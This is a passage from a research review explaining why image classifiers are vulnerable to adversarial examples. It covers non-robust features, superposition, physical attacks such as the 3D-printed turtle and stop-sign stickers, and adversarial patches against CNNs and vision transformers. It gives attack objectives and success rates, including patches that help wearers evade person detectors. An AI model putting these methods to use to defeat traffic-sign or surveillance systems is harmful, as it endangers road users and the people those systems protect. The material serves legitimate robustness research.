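| Standard training on images built with a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard training on images built with a standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. The control shows that the altering process did not cause the gain. The result also counts against attributing the weakness only to the network's design or training method, since both were ordinary here. However, at the larger budget, the new network's robust accuracy was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's. Ilyas and colleagues found that part of the gap arose because the artificial images differ from ordinary photographs.

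### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They used a targeted attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make a standard network assign each CIFAR-10 training image to a wrong class, then changed the image's label to that class. In one version, the target was always the next class on the list, so altered birds were labelled "cat" and altered cats were labelled "deer". A person would think every label in this set was wrong. They then trained a new network on the set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

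The new network classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though no training image labelled "cat" showed a cat. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have labelled cats as deer, and its accuracy would have been close to zero. Only the perturbations connected the images labelled "cat" with real cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to identify cats in ordinary photographs.

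When the researchers instead chose the target classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, networks scored 64.4% with fixed targets and 87.9% with random ones.

The figures for random targets need some caution, because *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features. Random relabelling removes any link between the visible object and the label, but the attack can push robust features slightly towards the target, which creates a weak new link between those features and the label. With fixed targets this doesn't help the network, because the visible object consistently predicts the wrong label and a small perturbation cannot reverse that.

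Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* offers a different explanation. The attacked network determined both the perturbations and the labels, so the new network might simply have copied its behaviour, which is known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be copying weights. They agreed that it may copy features, but argued that these would not help with new photographs unless they were useful in the first place. This seems right, so distillation is better seen as another description of the same result than as a rival explanation.

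Non-robust features could also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the wrongly labelled set they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the ResNet-50.

Adversarial perturbations may be partly understandable to people, although Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed untargeted perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs on 270 networks and averaged the results for each photograph. The averages often showed the outline of the original object with its brightness reversed. People who saw only these averages picked the right class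 out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. A perturbation from a single network looks like noise, but part of it evidently alters the visible object.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not contain useful features. His attack changes an image so that one network gives it the target label while ten others continue to label it correctly. It minimises

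L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the correct class and f_i one of the ten other networks. If a perturbation contained a pattern that really does help to identify the target class, the other networks would probably respond to it too. The second term removes such patterns.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary projected gradient descent. But only 0.8% of its perturbations produced the target label on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on his adversarial examples gave the correct label to 2.5% of ordinary test photographs and labelled 75.9% with the next class on the list, following the false rule that a person would have learned from the training set.

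His results also show that the original finding depends on the attack. With ordinary projected gradient descent at 8/255, the new network labelled 23.7% of the photographs correctly and followed the false rule for 40.4%. Under an L2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Non-robust features influenced both networks, but the visible objects had more influence on the first.

Nakkiran also created a task in which he argues that the data contain no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that measured overall brightness could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When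 he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so overfitting to the wrong labels had caused the weakness.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing flaws such as overfitting would not be enough to make networks robust. They also saw Nakkiran's result as further support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations without useful features did not transfer.

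This settles much of the dispute. Useful non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and standard attacks exploit them, but adversarial examples can exist without them. Nakkiran's objection to Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features is harder to answer. He argues that every data distribution has such features under this definition, because any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all the data. The definition therefore doesn't identify anything special about photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concede that it does not fully capture what they mean, and rely on their experiments instead.

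### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation looks at what happens inside a network when an attack succeeds, which the geometry and the data don't show. It starts from how networks store features. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and many researchers think the layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of these numbers. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

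For example, suppose a layer has two numbers to represent three features. It represents "cat" as the direction (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "wheel" as (−0.6, 0.8). The layer multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the stored numbers by those in the feature's direction and adds up the products.

A picture with a cat strength of 1.0 and a dog strength of 0.6 is stored as (1.0, 0.6), so the network labels it "cat". If an attacker adds a wheel pattern of strength 0.3, the stored numbers become

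(1.0 − 0.6 × 0.3, 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = (0.82, 0.84)

The "dog" reading is now higher than the "cat" reading, although the attacker has not changed the evidence for either animal. With three dimensions, all three directions could have been perpendicular, and the wheel pattern would have affected neither reading. The overlap rarely causes mistakes on ordinary photographs because few of them show both pets and wheels.

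With more features, the attacker can change each one less. If 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, strengthening each by 0.05 raises the reading for "dog" by 0.5. The individual changes may have nothing to do with dogs, which could explain why perturbations look like noise.

### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature appeared in the data, because networks store more features when each is rare. Across 30 networks, superposition and vulnerability rose together, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs with opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis then adversarially trained new networks on the same kinds of data, and these networks stored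 fewer features per dimension.

Real image classifiers are harder to test because nobody can list all of their features. Gorton and Lewis studied them with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstruction should be less accurate when more features overlap. It was more accurate for robust ResNet18 networks than for a standard one, which suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition in real classifiers too. Attacks with projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351.

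This evidence is indirect, because reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition, and Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in the real networks. They conclude that superposition is a major factor and think it may be the primary cause, but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much it contributes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more limited claim. They argue that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples but not necessary. They trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in an artificial input, after squeezing the input into fewer numbers than there were classes. From the directions that a network had learned, they derived the L2 perturbation that should work best against it. Each part of the input should change in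 proportion to

v_i · (w_k − w_j)

where v_i is the direction in which the network stores that part, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which it reads the original and target classes. In the example with pets and wheels, this gives −1 for cat, 1 for dog and 1.4 for wheel, so the best attack changes the wheel pattern most. Perturbations from projected gradient descent closely matched the predictions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. A value of 1 means that two patterns have exactly the same direction, and random perturbations scored about 0.

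When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. The researchers also varied which inputs tended to occur together. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on unrelated inputs, which each arranged their features differently, compared with 98% when the inputs were strongly related and the arrangements were nearly the same.

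The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the logits of vision transformers and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. The narrowest networks were also poor classifiers. They classified 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the widest. Attacks still succeeded on the wider networks, so overlap between class directions explains little of their weakness. Overlapping features in earlier layers might explain more, but the experiment did not measure them.

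*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing for non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of the four levels of rarity he tested, while standard networks kept all 100 at two of those levels. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it removes non-robust features, leaving the network fewer features to store.

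The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it likely. The strong features were thirty times as strong as the weak ones, so failing to reconstruct a weak feature adds about 1/900 as much to the squared error as failing to reconstruct a strong one. Elimadi acknowledges that a network reconstructing artificial data is very different from an image classifier.

### How the explanations fit together

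The explanations are mostly compatible because they explain different things. The geometric results put an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error for a given error rate. Non-robust features help explain why certain directions lead to errors and why different networks share them. Superposition describes how a network could store information in a way that makes it sensitive to these directions.

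The two groups disagree more directly about where robustness comes from. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's robustness depends on the data and the perturbation budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label. To distinguish these accounts, researchers would need to change superposition throughout an image classifier while keeping its training data the same. So far, Stevinson and colleagues have done this only for the layer before the logits.

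Each explanation also leaves something out. Geometry alone does not explain why a network can learn to recognise real cats by training on perturbed images of birds. Non-robust features do not explain Nakkiran's perturbations that fool one network and no other. Superposition does not easily explain his result with black and white images, where a network became fragile by fitting wrong labels even though a single measure of brightness was enough for the task.

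## How does an attack survive printing, lighting and viewing angle?

In a physical attack, the printer, the light and the camera change the pattern before it reaches the classifier, so a perturbation computed for one exact image may no longer cause a misclassification.

### From the computer to the classifier

Suppose an attacker computes a sticker that should make a classifier mislabel a stop sign. The printer cannot reproduce every colour on the screen, and the colours it can reproduce come out slightly wrong. The attacker may place the sticker a little too far to one side. Sun or shade changes its brightness, and a camera viewing the sign from an angle records a squeezed version of the pattern.

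Distance mainly damages fine detail. As the camera moves away, several printed dots fall on a single pixel, which records their average colour. If two neighbouring dots have brightness values of 0.45 and 0.55, the pixel records 0.50 and their difference is lost. A stripe many dots wide keeps its brightness and only becomes narrower. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) points out that resizing an image in software mixes colours in the same way. The pattern can therefore lose more detail after the camera takes the picture, because the software often crops the image to the sign and resizes it before classifying it.

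Cameras also add noise, and they differ in how they process images. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work showing that changing the camera can strongly affect whether an attack works.

### Photographs of printed images

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured how many attacks survive printing. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 network, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures.

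The researchers used the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and an iterative attack targeted at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. None of these attacks accounted for the printer or camera. The table shows the percentage of successful digital attacks that still caused a mistake after printing. Each test used 102 randomly chosen photographs.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
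|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 38.9 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Iterative, untargeted | 28.3 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 59.6 |
| Iterative, least likely class | 17.9 | 9.7 | 13.7 | 27.8 |

The simplest attack, which alters the image in a single step, survived printing and photography best. At a perturbation size of 16/255, it reduced the network's accuracy to 36.3% on the digital files and 36.4% on the photographs. The iterative least-likely-class attack reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but accuracy on the photographs was 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

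Tests of individual distortions support this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative ones. The experiment provides little evidence about viewing angle, since the researchers held the phone roughly straight in front of the page.

An attack that accounts for the printer and camera can do much better, even with faint perturbations. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with attacks that compute their loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the printouts. With budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, these attacks reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases, but performed poorly on the digital files. Printing errors were the main obstacle, though the printer was not photo-quality.

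### The objection from distance

A car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles, so an attack that works from only one position may not matter. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested this with YOLO, an object detector, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. A detector has to find objects in a whole scene, whereas a classifier labels an already cropped picture.

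The researchers altered 100 pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. Among the attacks that had worked on the digital files, the share that failed after printing rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

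Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one case it called a sign a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over many frames, so a few mistakes would do no harm.

This was good evidence against the attacks of the time, but those attacks had not been designed to work from several distances. The detector also missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left less for an attack to disrupt. Coarser patterns, computed with the one-step method on a traffic-sign classifier, actually worked better from farther away. The detector found 47% of these signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues left open whether a pattern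 could work under most viewing conditions.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this question in the same month. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, computes one pattern that works on average over many simulated views. If x is the original image or surface pattern, x′ the altered one and y* the attacker's target label, the attack maximises

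E_(t∼T)[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness, which the attacker draws from the distribution T. E is the average over these transformations. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label. The second term limits the visible change. In it, d is a colour distance that roughly follows human perception, and λ sets the weight of this term.

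Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so at each step the attack draws a new sample of views, averages the gradients and changes the pattern slightly. For a solid object, t is a simulated photograph in which every pixel is a weighted mixture of points on the object's surface plus a constant, so the attack can carry the gradient back from the photograph to the surface.

Athalye and colleagues sampled these ranges, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1:

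| What varies | Flat images | 3D-printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Rotation | Up to 22.5° either way | Any |
| Brightness added | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness multiplied by | Not sampled | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel multiplied by | Not sampled | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

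The changes to individual colour channels represent printing errors. Colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so the researchers sampled these errors rather than correcting for a single known one.

Averaging favours coarse patterns. Suppose the best perturbation for one exact view consists of stripes one pixel wide that alternately brighten and darken the image. If the camera shifts by one pixel, each bright stripe lands where a dark one should be and the perturbation pushes the score the wrong way, so its average effect over the two positions is zero. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, seven pixels in every eight still match after the shift and one works against the attack, so 75% of the effect remains.

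The pattern also has to be stronger, because it is a compromise that suits no single view exactly. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, an attack needs a smaller change to withstand rotation of up to 30° than rotation, movement and rescaling together. No pattern can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

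The method produced the chosen label in an average of 96.4% of simulated views for 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures and 83.4% for 200 simulated 3D objects.

### The turtle

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a perturbed surface pattern designed to make Inception v3 label it "rifle", a randomly chosen target. They took 100 photographs while walking around the turtle and moving it up and down. The network labelled it "rifle" in 82 of them, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It consistently recognised a turtle printed without the perturbation.

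A printed baseball was less successful than the turtle. The network gave the target label "espresso" in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the correct label in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

These results show that an adversarial object can work from many angles. They are weaker evidence about distance, because the largest simulated camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. The researchers also photographed only two objects and tested them on the same network they had used to compute the patterns.

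### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested a much wider range of distances, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, also averages over many views, but it uses real photographs of signs taken from different positions as well as simulated changes. It minimises

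λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*) ]

where x_i is one of the pictures, f the classifier and J the loss for the target label. T_i moves and distorts the perturbation δ to match the position of the sign in that picture.

The mask M is a grid with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros elsewhere. It keeps the perturbation on the sign, since an attacker cannot control the background. To choose where to put the mask, the researchers computed a perturbation over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then placed the mask over the areas where the changes were concentrated, and shaped it so that the stickers would look like graffiti.

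NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For each colour p in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from p to every printable colour q, then adds up the results:

NPS = Σ_p Π_q |p − q|

Suppose a printer can produce only three shades of grey, with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A shade of 0.5 scores zero because its distance from one of them is zero. A shade of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, so reducing the score means moving it towards a printable shade.

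The researchers tested their patterns on two classifiers. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. In the drive-by tests, they filmed it from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 miles per hour, then classified every tenth frame. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier labelled the stop sign as the chosen speed limit.

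| Pattern | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white stickers, abstract design | LISA-CNN | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stickers that resemble graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7 | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers, abstract design | GTSRB-CNN | 80 | 87.5 |

These were small research classifiers the team had trained itself, not systems from cars. LISA-CNN had three convolutional layers, distinguished 17 types of American sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. The team trained GTSRB-CNN on a German dataset after replacing the German stop signs with American ones. Some of the successes were also narrow. At 5 feet and 45°, for example, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

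The researchers also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, so poor alignment reduced the attacker's control over the label more than it reduced misclassification.

Lu and his co-authors replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers did not fool detectors. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) claimed to present the first adversarial examples that did, and Eykholt and colleagues reported extending their own method to the YOLO detector.

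### Keeping a pattern effective at a distance

Recent studies have improved the patterns, but distance still weakens most of them. Many of these studies test patches that people wear to avoid a person detector, and often report average precision. This score is 100% when the detector finds everyone without false alarms, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

Bagley and colleagues computed patches from blocks of uniform colour, which should survive the mixing of colours better than single pixels. The attack adjusts the shapes and colours of the blocks together. On digital images, their best patch reduced the average precision of the YOLOv2 detector to 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for an older patch and 92.23% for random noise. Grouping the pixels into blocks only after the optimisation left the precision at 30.64%, so the blocks have to be part of the optimisation from the start.

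In the physical tests, the researchers displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away. The new patches worked better than the older one at most distances, but all the patches tended to become less effective as the camera moved back, with some erratic exceptions. Results against other detectors in the same physical set-up were too poor to report.

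Other measurements also show a decline with distance, though its size varies:

- *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests 30 printed patches. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres. The patches were also less effective in brighter light.
- *AngleRoCL* (2025) uses a text-to-image generator to make patches that work from many angles. Their success rate was 91.73% close up and 4.39 percentage points lower at a greater distance.
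- Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put patterns around the edges of printed traffic signs and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier they had used to compute the patterns, and in 43.3% to 51.7% on three others. Its success fell with distance.

An exception is *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), where patches 24 centimetres wide worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. This fits Lu and colleagues' suggestion that a pattern works best at one particular distance. The tests stopped at 1.5 metres, which the paper describes as far range for surveillance, although many surveillance cameras are much farther from the people they record.

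These distances aren't directly comparable because the printed objects differ in size. A sheet of A4 paper, 21 centimetres wide, looks as wide at 1.5 metres as a 76-centimetre stop sign does at about 5.4 metres. Adjusted for size, Ji and colleagues' farthest test was at less than half the longest distance in the stop-sign study eight years earlier.

Physical tests are slow to repeat, and the light and camera position are hard to keep constant. *AdvScene* (2026) addresses this by reconstructing a real scene on a computer, then moving a simulated camera while the patch stays the same. Using one patch for every view is more realistic than computing a new pattern for each, because an attacker cannot change a printed patch once it is in place.

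### Glasses, light and film

Athalye and colleagues describe a 2016 attack in which Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames to make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. The frames cover few pixels, but the attacker can change those pixels a lot. Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score for this attack, along with a smoothness penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They computed each pattern from a set of photographs of the wearer and tested it from the front, in conditions much more stable than those on a road.

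Light can change how an object looks without leaving anything on it. Ji and colleagues list attacks that use projectors, lasers, neon light, reflections and shadows. An attacker can switch on a projector briefly from far away, but needs the equipment and suitable lighting. In Ji and colleagues' digital comparison, a shadow attack was about as successful as their own edge patterns, though this does not show how well real shadows would work.

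An attacker can put a translucent film on the camera instead of the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) uses a sticker with a pattern of dots. The attacker needs access to the camera but does not have to alter each object in view.

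## How can a small patch decide the label of a whole image?

An adversarial patch can change the label of scenes its designer has never seen, whereas an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign designs them for that sign. The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the VGG16 network labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

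### Computing the toaster patch

A faint perturbation is added to the image, but a patch replaces part of it. Brown and colleagues describe this with an operator A, which resizes and rotates the patch p and then pastes it over the image x at location l. In symbols,

A(p, x, l, t) = (1 − m) · x + m · p′

where t is the resizing and rotation, p′ is the patch after these changes, and the mask m is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. For a target label y*, the attack looks for the patch that maximises

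E_(x∼X, t∼T, l∼L) [ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

At each step, the computer pastes the patch onto a random photograph at a random position, size and angle, then adjusts the patch's pixels to make "toaster" more probable. This variant of Expectation over Transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, averages over photographs as well as views, so the finished patch cannot depend on any particular background.

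No perturbation budget applies inside the patch, so the attack can change a brightness value from 0.9 to 0.1, a difference of 204 brightness steps. Like a patch, a universal perturbation works on many photographs, but the attacker needs the digital file to add it. Anyone can print a patch that someone else has computed and shared.

### How large the patch has to be

Brown and colleagues computed one patch using five ImageNet networks together and tested it at each size on 400 photographs, placing it at random. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) report in *LaVAN* that this patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. That is a square of roughly 71 by 71 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. A patch disguised by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern needed about 35% of the image for a similar result.

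As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the patches. They also tried the printed patch on a commercial image-recognition app that they had not used to compute it. The patch sometimes worked, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Karmon and colleagues showed that much smaller patches can change the label if they don't have to survive printing, resizing or rotation. Their patches measured 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or about 2% of the area. They computed patches for 14 target classes on the Inception v3 network and pasted them into the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. The network assigned the target label in 74.1% of cases.

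A patch's success depended heavily on its target class. The "baseball" patch usually gave its class an average score above 0.9, while the "volcano" patch usually stayed below 0.2. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can easily imitate a local texture, such as the surface of a baseball, but not the overall structure of a volcano.

Averaging over positions mattered too. When the researchers computed a patch for one photograph and one exact position, without restricting it to valid pixel values, moving the patch by a single pixel restored the original label.

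### Why one region can outweigh the others

Many convolutional networks classify an image by averaging features from all its regions. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each of the 49 regions. The network averages these lists and computes the logits from the result. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues point out in *PatchGuard* (2020) that computing logits for each region and then averaging them gives the same answer, so each region's contribution can be examined separately.

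Suppose that 20 of the 49 regions show part of a banana, and each has a "banana" logit of 5. All the other logits are zero, except in one region with a patch, which has a "toaster" logit of 120. The averages are

banana: (20 × 5) / 49 = 2.04

toaster: (1 × 120) / 49 = 2.45

The network labels the picture "toaster", although 20 regions favour "banana" and only one favours "toaster", because ordinary averaging doesn't cap how much one region can add. If the patch raises its region's "toaster" logit to 350, the average over all 49 regions is 7.14, and softmax over these two classes gives "toaster" a probability of 99.4%. A majority vote among the regions would still choose "banana". So would an average that capped every regional logit at 10, because the patch could then add only 10/49, or 0.20, to the "toaster" average.

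Real patches can also affect regions they don't cover. Each region of ResNet-50's final grid can respond to an area of 483 by 483 pixels, which is wider than the photograph. The pixels near the centre of that area matter far more than those at its edges. Xiang and colleagues measured both effects with patches covering 3% of the image. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the share of regions whose own top label was wrong rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. The network's final label was wrong for 99.1% of the images, even though more than two-fifths of the regions still had the right top label.

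On the full set of ImageNet classes, the network mislabelled 99.9% of the patched photographs. The patches tended to produce extremely large regional logits for the wrong class, which explains how a minority of regions could determine the image's label. Some masking defences detect and remove these abnormally large values before averaging.

### Does the patch stand out to the network?

Brown and colleagues argue that because a training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, the network has to learn which object is the most prominent, or salient. They think a patch works because it is much more salient to the network than any real object.

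Karmon and colleagues argue that the patch does not dominate the classifier's decision. They used gradients to adjust pixels across the whole of each patched image to restore the correct label, and recorded which pixels changed most. If the patch dominated the decision, they reasoned, the largest changes should fall on it. But the 42 by 42 pixel square with the largest total change overlapped the patch in only 5.4% of cases. When they ranked the squares by their largest single change instead, the top square overlapped the patch in 0.6% of cases.

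This is weaker evidence against salience than it seems, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change, not how much a region already contributes. In the banana example, adding 1 to any region's "banana" logit raises the average by 1/49, so the gradient with respect to the regional logits is the same everywhere, even though the patch provides all the evidence for "toaster". The experiment does show that a defender can't rely on gradients to find a patch.

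### How a patch captures attention

In a vision transformer, a patch can also change how the network mixes information from different tiles. For a 224 by 224 photograph, ViT-B/16 has 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. In each layer, every tile has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a tile's query with the keys of all the tiles to decide how much of each tile's value to use. The weight that tile i gives to tile j is

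a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i is the query of tile i, k_j is the key of tile j, and d is the length of these lists. Tile i then receives the sum of all the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight a_ij. This calculation is called attention.

If all 196 keys match a query equally well, each tile gets a weight of 1/196, or 0.5%. Suppose instead that the score inside the exponential is 0 for 195 tiles and 5 for a tile that contains a patch. That tile gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 195), or 43% of the weight. With a score of 10, it gets 99%, and the other 195 tiles share the remaining 1%.

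To mislead the whole network, the patch has to get high attention scores from many queries at once. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that the queries in trained transformers often form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away, so a patch that moves its key towards the cluster of queries raises its score with nearly all of them. Training also makes the network more sensitive to such changes. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key weights can stretch an input by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

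Standard gradient attacks make little use of this weakness, because softmax saturates here too. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. They added a loss term that directly rewards high pre-softmax scores between the queries and the patch's key.

They tested the attack with a patch the size of one tile, about 0.5% of the image, in the top left corner of 1,000 photographs. ViT-B classified 85.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly. A strong standard attack reduced this to 3.1%, and the new term reduced it to 0.1%.

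In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) propose dividing the scores by a constant before softmax to make it harder for one tile to dominate. They report that this makes transformers more robust to patches. In the example above, dividing by 2 would lower the patch's score from 10 to 5 and its weight from 99% to 43%.

### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

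Gu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network by training ResNets with the same methods as DeiT, a family of vision transformers, and choosing pairs of similar size and clean accuracy. They then replaced whole tiles with adversarial patterns, or applied natural corruptions at the highest severity. The table gives the percentage of previously correctly classified images that each network then misclassified.

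| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial tile | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 4 adversarial tiles | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |
| 96 naturally corrupted tiles | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| All 196 tiles naturally corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

The transformers resisted natural corruption better but were easier to fool with a single adversarial tile. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, because a model can give little weight to a damaged tile, but an attacker can also redirect its attention. However, they lined the adversarial tiles up with DeiT's own grid, which probably helped the attack on the transformers, and a sticker in a real scene would rarely line up with that grid.

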